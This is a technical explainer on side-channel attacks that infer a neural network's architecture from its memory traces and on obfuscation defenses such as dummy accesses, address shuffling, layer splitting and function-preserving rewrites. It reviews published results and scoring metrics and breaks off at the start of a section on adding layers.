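# Obfuscating neural network structure against memory-trace analysis

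## What a memory trace reveals and how its obfuscation is scored

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives. The network's structure, or architecture, is the number, types and sizes of its layers and the connections between them. Its weights are the numbers that training sets inside each layer. A company that has paid for a good network usually wants to keep both secret. But the chip running the network has to read data from memory and write results back, and an observer who records that traffic can often work out the structure, even if the chip encrypts every value it sends.

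Trace obfuscation defends against an observer who tries to infer a neural network's structure from its memory trace. The trace records, in time order, the memory reads and writes of one run, their volumes, their timing and, in some settings, their addresses or the chip's cache statistics. The defender changes the work the chip does, for example by adding unneeded memory accesses or splitting one layer into several, to make the trace misleading without changing the network's outputs.

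Stealing a network's structure is useful to an attacker even without the weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), a survey of such attacks, treats the structure as a blueprint for copying the network or attacking it further. In *DeepSniffer* (2020), Hu, Liang and colleagues measured how much the structure helps with a further attack. They used substitute networks to alter images so that ResNet-18, a common image classifier, would mistake them for a class of the attacker's choosing. Between 14.6% and 25.5% of attempts succeeded with substitutes from unrelated families of networks, compared with 75.9% with substitutes built on the structure extracted from a trace. Substitutes from the ResNet family reached 43%, so a trace that reveals only the family still helps the attacker considerably.

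### What the chip moves

Most published tests use convolutional networks, which classify images. A convolutional layer takes in a feature map, which is a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers called channels. A color photograph has three channels. To compute an output channel, the layer slides a small square of weights, called a kernel, across each input channel. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products over all input channels and writes the sum into the output channel. Each output channel has its own set of kernels, one per input channel.

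Other layer types are simpler. A ReLU layer replaces negative numbers with zero. A pooling layer shrinks the map, typically by keeping the largest number in each small patch. A batch normalization layer rescales the values. A fully connected (or linear) layer links every input to every output and usually comes at the end of the network.

One convolutional layer in VGG-16, a well-known sixteen-layer classifier, uses 3×3 kernels to turn 64 channels into 128 on a 112×112 map. A border of zeros around the input keeps the output the same width and height. The layer has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights. It reads 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 input values and writes 112 × 112 × 128 = 1,605,632 output values. The layer table in *VGGNet* (2014) gives the same weight count plus 128 biases, constants that the layer adds to its outputs and that are too few to matter here.

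At four bytes per value, the weights take about 0.3 megabytes, the input map 3.2 and the output map 6.4. Chips have a small amount of fast memory next to the arithmetic units, and a bus connects them to a larger amount of slower memory (DRAM) on separate parts. *Fused Layer CNN Accelerators* (2016) explains that a chip that finishes each layer before starting the next must store the intermediate maps off-chip, because they are too large to keep on it. These transfers cross the bus, where someone with physical access can record them.

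### Reading the structure back

The clearest case is an accelerator, a chip built almost entirely for neural networks. In 2018 Hua, Zhang and Suh showed that an observer of such a chip can infer a network's structure from only the address of each memory access, its time, and whether it was a read or a write. *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, describes the attack step by step.

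The observer first finds the layer boundaries. One layer writes its output map and the next layer reads it, so the first read of a freshly written address (a read-after-write dependency) marks the start of the next layer. The observer then counts the distinct addresses between two boundaries and sorts them by use. Addresses that the chip only ever reads hold weights, those it wrote during the previous layer and now reads hold the input map, and those it now writes hold the output map. For the 64-to-128-channel layer, the counts are 73,728 for the weights, 802,816 for the input map and 1,605,632 for the output map.

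Then comes some algebra. Let $w$ be the width of a square map, $d$ its number of channels, $f$ the kernel width, $s$ the stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) and $p$ the zeros added to the width, both sides together. The counts have to satisfy

$$w_{in}^2 d_{in} = 802{,}816, \quad w_{out}^2 d_{out} = 1{,}605{,}632, \quad f^2 d_{in} d_{out} = 73{,}728, \quad w_{out} = \frac{w_{in} - f + p}{s} + 1,$$

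with $p$ smaller than $f$. Suppose the observer has already solved the previous layer and so knows that the input is 112 wide with 64 channels. The weight equation reduces to $f^2 d_{out} = 1{,}152$. Eight kernel widths divide that evenly, and only $f = 3$ with $d_{out} = 128$ also gives a whole-number output width no larger than 112. The layer is solved.

Without its neighbor, the layer could not be identified from its three counts alone. A 6×6 kernel that moves two steps at a time over a 224×224 map with 16 channels, and also produces 128 channels, gives the same counts. It also needs the same 925 million multiplications, so the running-time check, which Mohammadi and colleagues list as the attack's last filter, would not separate the two either. Because different layers can match in this way, the observer works forward from the network's input, whose size is known, and some ambiguity can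 still remain. The attacker trains all the remaining candidates and keeps the most accurate. Liu and colleagues ran the attack on simulated traces of four small networks with four to eight layers, and it left 4, 6, 1 and 8 candidates.

Graphics processors (GPUs) make this harder. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), the preprint of DeepSniffer, explains that a GPU may carry out one convolution as more than ten separate programs, that the software library chooses among seven convolution methods while the network runs, and that caches absorb part of the memory traffic before it reaches the bus. (GPU programmers also call these programs kernels, but they are unrelated to the 3×3 squares above.) Exact counting therefore fails, and the attacker needs a statistical method.

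DeepSniffer borrows its method from speech recognition. For each program, the attacker records the running time, the volumes of data read and written, the ratio of input to output volume and, if addresses are visible, how far back in the sequence the program's inputs originate. A recurrent neural network, the predictor, takes the whole series of records and returns the most probable sequence of layers. Using the whole series reduces errors considerably. Hu and colleagues got about 30% of the programs wrong when they classified each one on its own, but a predictor that has learned that a ReLU often follows a convolution and that two linear operations rarely occur in a row can correct many of those errors. They trained the predictor on 80% of a set of 8,500 randomly generated networks, using an Nvidia K40 and the GPU's own performance counters as a stand-in for a probe on the bus. It then made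 about two mistakes per hundred layers on AlexNet and VGG-19, four on ResNet-34 and fourteen on NASNet-Large, which has a much more complex structure.

The attacker then works out how the layers connect and how large their feature maps are. If a layer reads addresses that an earlier layer wrote, the attacker infers a connection between them, which takes only a partial record of the addresses. The attacker estimates map sizes from the ReLU layers, because more than 98% of their reads miss the cache and the volume of data on the bus is therefore nearly the true size of the map. The method recovers map sizes well but exact channel counts less well. Hu and colleagues picked channel counts that fitted, and their doctored images still worked.

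### What the attacker can see

An observer on the bus with full addresses is one kind of attacker. Tests of obfuscation on GPUs have mostly assumed others. Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, which describes a tool that rewrites a network to disguise its trace, distinguish three views:

- latency only, meaning the number of clock cycles that each operator takes (an operator is one step of the compiled network, such as a convolution together with the ReLU after it);
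- latency and DRAM traffic, meaning also how much each operator reads from and writes to off-chip memory;
- latency, DRAM traffic and cache counters, which add the volumes, hit rates and utilization of the two levels of on-chip cache.

The cache alone can leak much of a network's structure. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) used it on ordinary processors to cut the possible structures of a VGG network from more than 10³⁵ to 16.

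Li and colleagues took their measurements with Nvidia's profiling software, which gives cleaner numbers than a real side channel would, so the attacker they tested was stronger in that respect than an actual attacker is likely to be. It was weaker in another, because none of the three views contains the addresses needed to follow read-after-write dependencies. A defense that does well against all three views may still fail against the kind of analysis that Hua, Zhang and Suh used.

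Oblivious RAM removes those dependencies. It leaves the network's arithmetic alone and disguises where the data sit, so that an observer cannot tell whether two accesses touched the same location. The protection is backed by a proof, and Liu and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that the pattern of addresses reveals nothing about the program. Running time stays visible, as does the number of accesses unless the designer pads it. Each original access turns into a number of accesses that grows at least with the logarithm of the memory's size, and Hu and colleagues put the bandwidth overhead at up to tenfold, which they consider impractical for GPUs. Trace obfuscation leaves the addresses visible and changes the computation instead. It often adds a few percent to running time, but it comes with no proof, and whether the changed trace misleads an attacker depends on how that attacker reads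 it.

### Two ways to mislead

An obfuscated trace can defeat a predictor by causing it to misidentify the computation that ran. Li and colleagues took a 3×3 convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels from VGG-19, the same shape as the layer above, and obfuscated it, which increased latency by 2%. The predictor estimated that the layer had 207 input and 93 output channels. None of the tool's changes can remove an output channel, so no layer with 93 output channels ran on the chip.

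The attacker can also be misled when the predictor is right. If the defender splits a convolution into four smaller ones and joins their outputs, the chip runs four convolutions, and a perfect predictor will report four. The attacker then has a correct description of the running network, but not of the original. Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) mean this case when they write in *NeuroUnlock* that attacks on an obfuscated network extract the wrong computation graph.

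Obfuscation can cause an attacker's predictor to misread the trace, or the predictor can read the trace correctly but recover an equivalent network instead of the original. Predictors are usually trained on undefended networks, so an attacker may be able to eliminate misreadings by retraining on defended ones. Retraining does not help after a correct reading, because the attacker already has an accurate description of the equivalent network. The attacker must then work out the original from it, which Ahmadi and colleagues trained a translation model to do. I expect a defense that relies on only one of these effects to be more fragile than its score suggests, and the usual scores do not show which effect produced them.

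### Layer error rate and dimension error rate

The standard score for a recovered layer sequence is the layer error rate (LER). Write $L$ for the sequence that the attacker recovers and $L^*$ for the true one. Then

$$\mathrm{LER} = \frac{\mathrm{ED}(L, L^*)}{|L^*|},$$

where $\mathrm{ED}$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, and $|L^*|$ is the length of the true sequence. In tests of obfuscation the true sequence is that of the original network, before any disguise.

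A network might have four layers: convolution, pooling, convolution and fully connected. An attacker who misses the pooling layer needs one insertion to correct the predicted sequence, so the LER is 1/4, or 0.25. Mistaking the pooling layer for a convolution also gives an LER of 0.25, because correcting it takes one substitution.

For the size of a single layer, Li and colleagues define the dimension error rate (DER). With $c$ and $j$ for the recovered input and output channels, and stars for the original ones,

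$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{|c - c^*|}{c^*} + \frac{|j - j^*|}{j^*}.$$

Reading a (64, 128) layer as (207, 93) gives 143/64 + 35/128, or about 2.51. The calculation does not use kernel size or stride.

Both scores need a baseline, since predictors make mistakes on undefended networks too. Li and colleagues measured their baseline on randomly generated networks and layers, using a GTX-1660 for networks that take 32×32 images and an RTX-3090 for 224×224 images. The ranges cover predictors of several sizes.

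| Attacker's view | LER, 32×32 | LER, 224×224 | DER, 32×32 | DER, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency only | 0.077–0.126 | 0.178–0.303 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.16 |
| Latency and DRAM traffic | 0.023–0.100 | 0.027–0.044 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Latency, DRAM traffic and cache counters | 0.000–0.013 | 0.000–0.004 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

On an undefended network, a predictor that uses latency alone gets up to three in ten layers wrong on the larger images, so a high LER against that attacker is weak evidence that a defense works. With cache counters, the error on an undefended network is close to zero, so the defense causes almost all of the error that appears after obfuscation.

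Ahmadi and colleagues write that the LER should be "close to or higher than 1" to stop such attacks safely. An attacker who recovers nothing scores exactly 1 on any network, because turning an empty sequence into the true one takes $|L^*|$ insertions. This is not quite the same as 1 being a threshold for safety.

The LER can exceed 1 only if the attacker recovers a sequence longer than the true one. If the recovered sequence is no longer than the true one, substitutions can correct its entries and insertions can supply the missing layers, for a total of at most $|L^*|$ edits and an LER of at most 1. The best-known example of a higher score is the LER of 2.44 that Li and colleagues report for ResNet-18, with 2% added latency, against predictors with cache counters. It corresponds to 44 edits on a true sequence of about 18 layers, so the predictors returned at least 44 layers on average.

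Adding layers does not make the original network safe. In the four-layer network described earlier, the defender could split each of the two convolutions into four parallel ones, followed by an operation that joins their results. The chip would then run twelve operations. A predictor that lists all twelve correctly would score 2.0, twice the score of the empty guess, because its list is eight deletions away from the original. Yet an attacker who sees two groups of four small convolutions, each feeding a join, has a fair chance of guessing the original layers.

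A score below 1 does not show that the trace leaked anything. If eight of a network's ten layers are convolutions, someone who guesses "ten convolutions" without seeing a trace scores 0.2. The score also depends on the length of the original sequence. An extra 44 layers give a score of 2.44 if the original has 18 layers and 0.29 if it has 152. Li and colleagues note this effect in their own results, where the short VGG-11 and VGG-13 score high and the longer ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 score low.

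The DER has the same weakness with a different threshold. A guess of zero input and zero output channels scores 2, because an underestimate can add at most 1 per term while an overestimate can add any amount. Nearly nine-tenths of the 2.51 above comes from overestimating the input channels, and the output count was only 27% off. A correct reading can also raise the DER. If the defender widens the 64 and 128 channels by a quarter, to 80 and 160, an attacker who reads both numbers exactly scores 0.5.

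## Dummy memory operations and false dependencies

The simplest way to change a memory trace is to add dummy accesses, which are reads or writes that the computation does not need. The chip can insert them without changing the network's layers or weights. The amount of protection depends mostly on where the dummy accesses go and whether anything later in the run uses them.

### Random noise

Hu and colleagues tested untargeted noise against their own attack, DeepSniffer. They changed each program's read and write volumes by random amounts in the traces of their held-out validation networks.

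| Noise on read and write volumes | none | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average LER | about 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Ahmadi and colleagues report that the LER rose from 0.08 to 0.16 as noise increased from 5% to 30%. (Their text gives the 15% level as 20%.) But the LER was already about 0.08 without noise, so 5% noise had no measurable effect. At 30%, the attacker made about one mistake in every six layers instead of one in every twelve.

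The predictor handles the noise well partly because the differences between layer types are much larger than the noise. A ReLU layer reads as much as it writes, while a pooling layer that keeps one number from each 2×2 patch reads four times as much as it writes. If each volume is off by at most 30%, the measured ratio of reads to writes lies between 0.54 and 1.86 for the ReLU layer and between 2.15 and 7.43 for the pooling layer. These ranges do not overlap, so this ratio still distinguishes the two layers.

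Noise reduces prediction accuracy more when two layer types already look alike, as ReLU and batch normalization do because each reads as much data as it writes. The predictor can still use the usual order of layers to tell them apart, which helps most in complex networks. Even without noise, a classifier that treated each program separately had an LER of 0.18 on simple networks and 0.5 on complex ones, compared with 0.065 and 0.104 for the predictor that used the whole sequence.

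Hu and colleagues altered recorded numbers instead of running dummy accesses on the GPU, which favored the attacker because the running times were unaffected. The test also did not measure the defense's overhead. Real dummy traffic would slow some programs down and might confuse the predictor more. However, they describe adding noise only to the validation traces, and a predictor trained on noisy traces would probably make fewer mistakes.

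The noise also distorts the size estimates, an error that the LER does not measure. A 30% error in a ReLU layer's traffic becomes a 30% error in the map size that DeepSniffer infers from it. In networks like VGG, where channel counts and map widths mostly change by factors of two, an attacker could often correct the error by rounding.

Hu and colleagues concluded that dummy operations might work better if they imitated read-after-write dependencies.

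### Shuffling around the layer boundaries

Liu and colleagues target the dependencies directly by hiding real ones. They assume an attacker who can see every memory address the accelerator accesses, knows the defense, and can tell its housekeeping traffic from the network's own accesses.

The first read-after-write reveals a layer boundary, so Liu and colleagues obscure its timing. The chip opens a window of $2^b$ clock cycles around each boundary, where $b$ is the shuffle budget, with the boundary at a random position inside the window. They tried values of $b$ from 6 to 9, which give windows of 64 to 512 cycles. The network makes at most one memory access per cycle, so it can access at most $2^b$ addresses in a window.

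When the window opens, the chip takes the addresses that the network is about to use, adds some others at random, and rearranges their contents in a secret order. It does this with an oblivious shuffle, a procedure whose reads and writes look the same whatever the new order is. In the simplest version, the chip reads the whole set into private memory in address order, then writes it back in address order, with every value newly encrypted and in its new place. Until the window closes, the observer sees accesses to the set but cannot tell which of them involve inputs, outputs or weights, and so cannot find the first read-after-write. After the shuffle, accesses have no added overhead, unlike with oblivious RAM.

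The defense protects the layers' sizes but not their number, because the observer can count the shuffles and there is one for each layer boundary.

For one layer, let $R$ and $W$ be the numbers of distinct addresses that the network reads and writes between the two boundaries. Let $z_{in}$, $z_{out}$ and $z_f$ be the numbers of input values, output values and weights. On an undefended chip, the attacker counts all three directly. With shuffling alone, the attacker has to guess where the two boundaries lie, and for each guess knows that

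$$R = z_{in} + z_f, \qquad W = z_{out}, \qquad z_{in} \ge k_{in}, \qquad z_f \ge k_f.$$

Here $k_{in}$ and $k_f$ are the numbers of input values and weights that the layer has already read when its closing window opens. (Liu and colleagues write the last two conditions at greater length and with a sign reversed, but their explanation implies the form given here.) The attacker can work out both numbers because the chip stores each kind of data at consecutive addresses. The addresses in use just before and after a window therefore show how much of each kind the network used inside it.

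The second measure removes that clue by scattering the whole address space at random when the owner compiles the network, so neighboring addresses no longer hold the same kind of data. The attacker can no longer use the conditions with $k_{in}$ and $k_f$ and has only the two equations for $R$ and $W$. Scattering adds no memory accesses during a run, but it would not be enough on its own, because the chip still reads a value from the same address where it wrote it.

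Dummy accesses are the third measure. Inside each window, the chip makes sure to read and write every address in the shuffled set once, whether the network needs it or not. The attacker's counts now include the dummies, and the equations become inequalities:

$$R \ge z_{in} + z_f, \qquad W \ge z_{out}.$$

More dummy operations would be wasted because a second read of the same address is visible as a repeat and so does not add to the number of distinct addresses.

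To attack the full defense, Liu and colleagues try every pair of possible boundary positions for each layer, which comes to 4,096 pairs per layer at the smallest budget and 262,144 at the largest. For each pair, they list the sizes that the inequalities allow, then solve the equations for width, channels and kernel for each combination of sizes. They ran this attack on the four small networks they had used to test the original attack. The last four columns of the table give the extra memory accesses with all three measures in place.

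| Network | Input | Convolutional + fully connected layers | Candidates without defense | 64-cycle window | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28×28×1 | 2 + 2 | 4 | 4.36% | 11.35% | 12.07% | 35.21% |
| 2 | 32×32×1 | 3 + 2 | 6 | 9.31% | 26.44% | 37.95% | 87.58% |
| 3 | 32×32×3 | 4 + 3 | 1 | 2.49% | 3.99% | 9.41% | 17.16% |
| 4 | 64×64×3 | 5 + 3 | 8 | 1.76% | 3.12% | 6.79% | 17.41% |
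| Average | | | | 4.48% | 11.23% | 16.56% | 39.34% |

The number of candidate structures grew exponentially with the budget and tended to do so with the number of layers. Liu and colleagues report the counts only in a plot, whose scale for the eight-layer network runs to 10²⁰. With all three measures, the count was many orders of magnitude higher than with any other combination they tried. Without the dummies, the average overhead was still 4.11% at the smallest budget and 37.67% at the largest, so nearly all of the overhead comes from the shuffles.

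Liu and colleagues argue that the defense scales well because the overhead depends on the size of the window relative to the layer, and so does not rise as networks get larger. But the same ratio limits the attacker's uncertainty. The VGG-16 layer that turns 64 channels into 128 writes 1,605,632 values. All the dummies fall inside the windows, so every write between the windows is real, and two windows at the largest budget cover at most 1,024 addresses. The attacker therefore knows the output size to within 0.1%. Many combinations of whole numbers may still fit in that range, but few will have a width and a channel count that a designer would choose.

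The smallest test network, by contrast, has an input of only 784 values, and a 512-cycle window can cover most of it. The modified attack also ignores the lower limit that the real writes supply, which probably inflates the candidate counts. The growth in candidates on these networks is therefore weak evidence about a large network at the same budget.

### Writes that nothing reads

*NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) gives a simpler objection to dummy writes. A real layer writes its output because the next layer needs it, so an attacker who has recorded the whole run can discard every write to an address that the next layer never reads. In the paper's example, a scaled-down first layer of VGG-16 with 32×32 color images, the defense adds 784 dummy writes to 1,568 real ones. An attacker who counted them all would overestimate the output size by half, but discarding the unread writes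 gives the exact count.

If the filter catches every dummy write, $W \ge z_{out}$ becomes $W = z_{out}$ again. One layer's output is the next layer's input, so the attacker recovers the size of every feature map between layers. The attacker still has only an upper limit on the size of the weights, $z_f \le R - z_{in}$, because a dummy read leaves nothing behind to check later.

The filter would probably miss a few dummies in the full design of Liu and colleagues. The shuffled sets contain addresses of every kind, and the filter would classify a dummy write as useful if it went to the address of a weight the next layer needs. At each boundary, the filter could miss at most one window's worth of writes this way.

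A dummy write survives the filter only if the chip later reads the data, and Shrivastava and Sarangi add that the chip must then write something back as well. The defender is then building a false dependency rather than adding isolated accesses.

### False layers in DNNCloak

*DNNCloak* (Che and Wang, 2022) was an earlier defense built around false dependencies. Its authors argue that shuffling cannot hide the real dependencies, because the chip still writes out most of each feature map in one layer and reads it back in the next. They also object that the chip would need a huge table to track shuffled addresses, although Liu and colleagues compute the new positions with a keyed function instead of storing them. Che and Wang also argue that a few false dependencies would not help, because the real ones would vastly outnumber them. DNNCloak therefore creates many false dependencies by dividing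 convolutional layers into sublayers.

The same 64-to-128-channel layer can be divided into two sublayers. The first reads half of the input map (401,408 values) and writes half of the output map (802,816 values). The second reads the other half of the input and writes the other half of the output. It also reads the 802,816 values that the first sublayer wrote, but does not use them in its arithmetic. The chip reads them only to create a read-after-write dependency, which an attacker will take for the start of a new layer.

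The chip divides each layer into a random number of sublayers, and the average number is called the divide rate. Che and Wang mostly use a rate of 32.

Dividing layers disguises the number of layers, but the sizes of the pieces still add up to the size of the original map. DNNCloak therefore keeps a random share of each map in a small on-chip buffer and sends only the rest to memory. The next layer reads the kept share from the buffer, so that share never crosses the bus. Che and Wang give the size of VGG-16's maps as 1 to 6 megabytes per layer, or 32 to 192 kilobytes per sublayer at a divide rate of 32. A 32-kilobyte buffer could hold all of the smallest piece but at most a sixth of the largest.

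Che and Wang measured 95.25 memory accesses per millisecond in convolutional layers and only 31.52 in pooling layers, so the rate alone could show where one type ends and the other begins. DNNCloak therefore also adds ordinary dummy accesses to the pooling layers until the rates match, which roughly triples their traffic. These dummies would have to be reads to get past the filter that removes unread writes. A randomizer scatters the addresses so that the dummies do not stand out and a layer's weights are no longer stored in one block.

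Che and Wang simulated the memory system for LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. At a divide rate of 32 with a 32-kilobyte buffer, dividing and buffering took between 6% and 28% more memory cycles than an undefended network, with a geometric mean of about 14%. Adding dummy accesses in the pooling layers raised the average to 26%, so the dummies account for nearly half of the average overhead. Che and Wang had expected them to matter little because pooling takes up a small part of the running time. LeNet, which has as many pooling layers as convolutional ones, gained proportionally more dummies than the other three networks.

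The paper's headline figure is a 14% reduction in memory cycles compared with the undefended network. That saving comes from a separate part of DNNCloak that protects the weights. It stores the weights in scrambled order, with a small encrypted key for restoring the order, and sets the smallest 40% to zero so that the chip need not store or fetch them. On VGG-16, this pruning alone cut memory cycles by 32% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%. An owner could prune an undefended network too, so the 26% increase in memory cycles is a fairer measure of the overhead of hiding the structure.

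As a measure of security, Che and Wang report how many original structures an attacker would have to consider for AlexNet. They also report the network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, after retraining with the extra sublayers.

| Divide rate | Possible structures | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 24 | 57.30% |
| 8 | 5.53 × 10⁸ | 43.56% |
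| 16 | 8.94 × 10¹⁰ | 11.56% |
| 32 | 1.28 × 10¹³ | 0.91% |

The accuracies are for an attacker who treats every apparent layer as real. At the highest rate, this attacker's network does no better than random guessing, which gives 1% accuracy with a hundred classes.

The counts of possible structures rest on a specific assumption. AlexNet has eight layers with weights, so at a divide rate of $r$ the attacker sees $8r$ apparent layers. To recover the original, the attacker has to cut that sequence into eight consecutive groups, which means choosing 7 of the $8r - 1$ gaps. The number of ways to do so is

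$$\binom{8r-1}{7},$$

and for rates of 8, 16 and 32 this gives exactly the three large numbers in the table. The count therefore belongs to an attacker who knows that there are eight layers but has no idea which of the apparent boundaries are real. It says nothing about how hard it is to tell a real boundary from a false one. A clue that could do that reliably would reduce the number of groupings to one at any divide rate.

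### Unchanged values

Shrivastava and Sarangi propose a way for an attacker to identify dummy writes. In their description of DNNCloak, the second sublayer reads the first sublayer's output, then writes its own output and rewrites the first sublayer's output unchanged. The attacker compares the data stored at each address before and after these writes. A write in a real network rarely leaves the data unchanged, so the attacker marks the writes that do as dummies and discards the false dependency along with them. Shrivastava and Sarangi say this works even if the chip encrypts the data and the addresses "with the same key."

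Whether an attacker can tell that a write left a value unchanged depends on the kind of encryption. Under direct encryption, the same value with the same key always produces the same ciphertext, so the attacker can see that nothing has changed without knowing the value. In counter-mode encryption, the chip generates a fresh string of bits, called a pad, from the key and a counter for every write, and flips the bits of the value wherever the pad has a 1. Suppose the value is 1011. With the pad 0110, the chip writes 1101. If it writes the same value again with the pad 0011, the attacker sees 1000. The stored bits differ even though the key is the same, so comparing them reveals an unchanged value only if the chip also reuses the pad.

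Che and Wang specify counter-mode encryption and state that pads are never reused, so the filter should fail wherever the chip encrypts its feature maps this way. However, the 26% overhead probably does not include encrypting the maps, because full encryption alone took 59% more memory cycles in the same simulation. If the maps crossed the bus unencrypted, the attacker could compare them directly. Protection from this filter may therefore require more than 26% overhead.

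The filter also works only if the chip rewrites the old values, and Che and Wang do not describe such a step. In their account, the two sublayers' outputs add up to the size of the original map, so they do not include a second copy of the first half. If the second sublayer only reads the old values, the filter has no unchanged writes to detect.

The shuffle of Liu and colleagues relies on a similar assumption. Their attacker sees only addresses, access types and times, and they require the chip to re-encrypt every value as it moves. If a value kept the same ciphertext, an observer of the data lines could match old positions to new ones and recover the secret order.

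NPUFort, a 2019 accelerator design, also encrypts data. *SparseLock* (2023) compares several defenses and lists NPUFort as having partial encryption and no protection against attacks that infer the network's structure. Shrivastava and Sarangi likewise write that it leaks its memory access pattern.

Even with perfect encryption, an attacker may be able to tell DNNCloak's false boundaries from the real ones by the addresses alone. All sublayers of a layer use the same weights, which Che and Wang keep on the chip so that later sublayers don't have to fetch them again. New read-only addresses would therefore appear on the bus when a real layer begins, but not at the false boundaries that follow.

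Large layers would also be exposed. A VGG-16 layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has 2.36 million weights, about 9.4 megabytes at four bytes each, while Che and Wang put the main buffer of a typical accelerator at 100 to 500 kilobytes. The chip would therefore have to fetch the weights again for every sublayer, and the repeated addresses would show which sublayers belong together. The randomizer changes where a weight is stored, but it maps each address to exactly one other, so the weight would stay at its new address until the key changes. An attacker who knows the design could use the repeated addresses to group AlexNet's 256 apparent layers into the original eight, although the on-chip buffer would still obscure their sizes.

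## Rewriting the network into an equivalent one

Dummy accesses move data that does not affect the network's result, so an attacker can try to filter them out. With a function-preserving rewrite, the chip instead runs a network with different layers that gives the same output for every input. Later layers read the extra data and use it in their arithmetic, so an attacker cannot remove it by filtering out writes that are never read.

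The rewrites come from research on training. In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) introduced widening and deepening, which enlarge a trained network without changing its function, so that training can continue from there instead of starting from scratch. *Path-Level Network Transformation for Efficient Architecture Search* (2018) extended the idea to changes in a network's parallel paths. Li and colleagues were the first to use such rewrites against side channels. They took most of them from architecture search, where a program looks for better network designs, and added input-wise branching and dummy additions.

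The table shows the effect on the layer from the first section, which turns 64 channels into 128 on a 112×112 map. For deepening and skipping, the table describes the added layer, which runs alongside the unchanged original layer.

| Version | Convolutions | Weights in each | Map values each reads | Map values each writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64→128, 3×3 | 73,728 | 802,816 | 1,605,632 |
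| Output-wise branching | two of 64→64, 3×3 | 36,864 | 802,816 | 802,816 |
| Input-wise branching | two of 32→128, 3×3 | 36,864 | 401,408 | 1,605,632 |
| Preceding layer widened by 1.25 | 80→128, 3×3 | 92,160 | 1,003,520 | 1,605,632 |
| Kernel widening | 64→128, 5×5 | 204,800 | 802,816 | 1,605,632 |
| Deepening | added 128→128, 1×1 | 16,384 | 1,605,632 | 1,605,632 |
| Skipping | added 128→128, 3×3 | 147,456 | 1,605,632 | 1,605,632 |

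### Splitting a layer

Output-wise branching divides a layer's output channels between smaller layers and joins the results. Write $X$ for the input map, $W$ for the layer's weights and $*$ for convolution. If $W_a$ holds the kernels for the first 64 output channels and $W_b$ those for the other 64, then

$$W * X = \mathrm{Concat}(W_a * X,\ W_b * X).$$

The output is unchanged because each output channel has its own kernels and does not depend on the other output channels. ReLU and batch normalization also treat each channel separately, so they can come before or after the join.

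Input-wise branching divides the input channels instead. With $X_c$ and $X_d$ for the two halves of the input, and $W_c$ and $W_d$ for the weights that apply to them,

$$W * X = W_c * X_c + W_d * X_d.$$

A convolution adds up its products over all input channels, and this rewrite only splits that sum in two. The network has to add the halves before it applies ReLU. If the two halves give 3 and −2 at some position, the correct result is ReLU(1) = 1, but applying ReLU to each half first gives 3 + 0 = 3. The network must also add the layer's bias only once. A correct rewrite gives the same outputs in exact arithmetic, but on a chip the last digits can differ slightly because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding.

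On a GPU, splitting a layer adds operators to the trace and makes each one smaller. The parts can be unequal, although Li and colleagues used only even splits into two or four.

Output-wise branching may hide nothing from the address-counting attack on accelerators. Neither half of the split layer reads what the other wrote, so if both write directly into their places in the final map, the observer sees no boundary between them and gets the same three counts as for the original layer. The chip reads each input address again for the second half, but this doesn't change the counts because the attack counts only distinct addresses. A separate joining step would create a boundary, but it would look like a layer that has no weights and writes as much as it reads, which an attacker could recognize as a copy.

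Input-wise branching changes the counts. Each half writes a full-size map of partial sums, so an attacker counts 3,211,264 output values before the addition begins. No single convolution matches both that count and the other two. An attacker who considers only single layers therefore cannot find the right sizes, but one who allows for two branches can.

### Adding channels

Widening gives a layer extra output channels. *Net2Net* makes each extra channel a copy of an existing one and divides the next layer's weights for that channel by the number of copies. Suppose a channel has the value 6 at some position and the next layer multiplies it by 0.5, so it contributes 3. With two copies of the channel, each with a weight of 0.25, the total contribution is still 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.

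For the general formula, let $g(j)$ be the original channel that channel $j$ of the wider layer copies, and let $n_r$ be the number of channels in the wider layer that copy original channel $r$, including the original itself. If $W^{(i)}_{k,j}$ is the weight (or kernel) from input channel $k$ to output channel $j$ of layer $i$, the new weights are

$$U^{(i)}_{k,j} = W^{(i)}_{k,g(j)}, \qquad U^{(i+1)}_{j,m} = \frac{W^{(i+1)}_{g(j),m}}{n_{g(j)}}.$$

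Copies have the same inputs and weights, so their outputs stay equal under any activation function, the function (such as ReLU) that a network applies to each number a layer produces. Widening therefore works with every common activation. Chen and colleagues also sometimes added a little noise to the copies so that further training could make them different. A defender who does no further training can leave out the noise, so that the widened network computes exactly what the original did.

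In the running example, the defender duplicates 16 of the preceding layer's 64 output channels, widening it by a factor of 1.25 to 80 channels. The 64-to-128-channel layer then becomes an 80-to-128-channel layer with 3 × 3 × 80 × 128 = 92,160 weights. Both layers move more data. An observer who counts addresses can work out the new layer's dimensions the same way as before, but finds 80 input channels instead of 64.

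After copying a channel, the defender must adjust the rest of the network to match, or the rewrite fails. Batch normalization has its own scale for each channel, so a copied channel needs a copy of its scale. A ResNet adds the output of one layer to an earlier feature map, so both maps need the same extra channels in the same positions. The defender cannot widen the last layer, because its channels are the network's output.

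A simpler version needs no copies. *ObfuNAS* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2022) sets the extra channels' incoming weights to zero and their outgoing weights to random values. The extra channels then contain only zeros if the bias is zero and the activation function maps 0 to 0. ReLU does, but the logistic sigmoid maps 0 to 0.5. All-zero channels would also stand out if the feature maps crossed the bus unencrypted.

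### Adding layers

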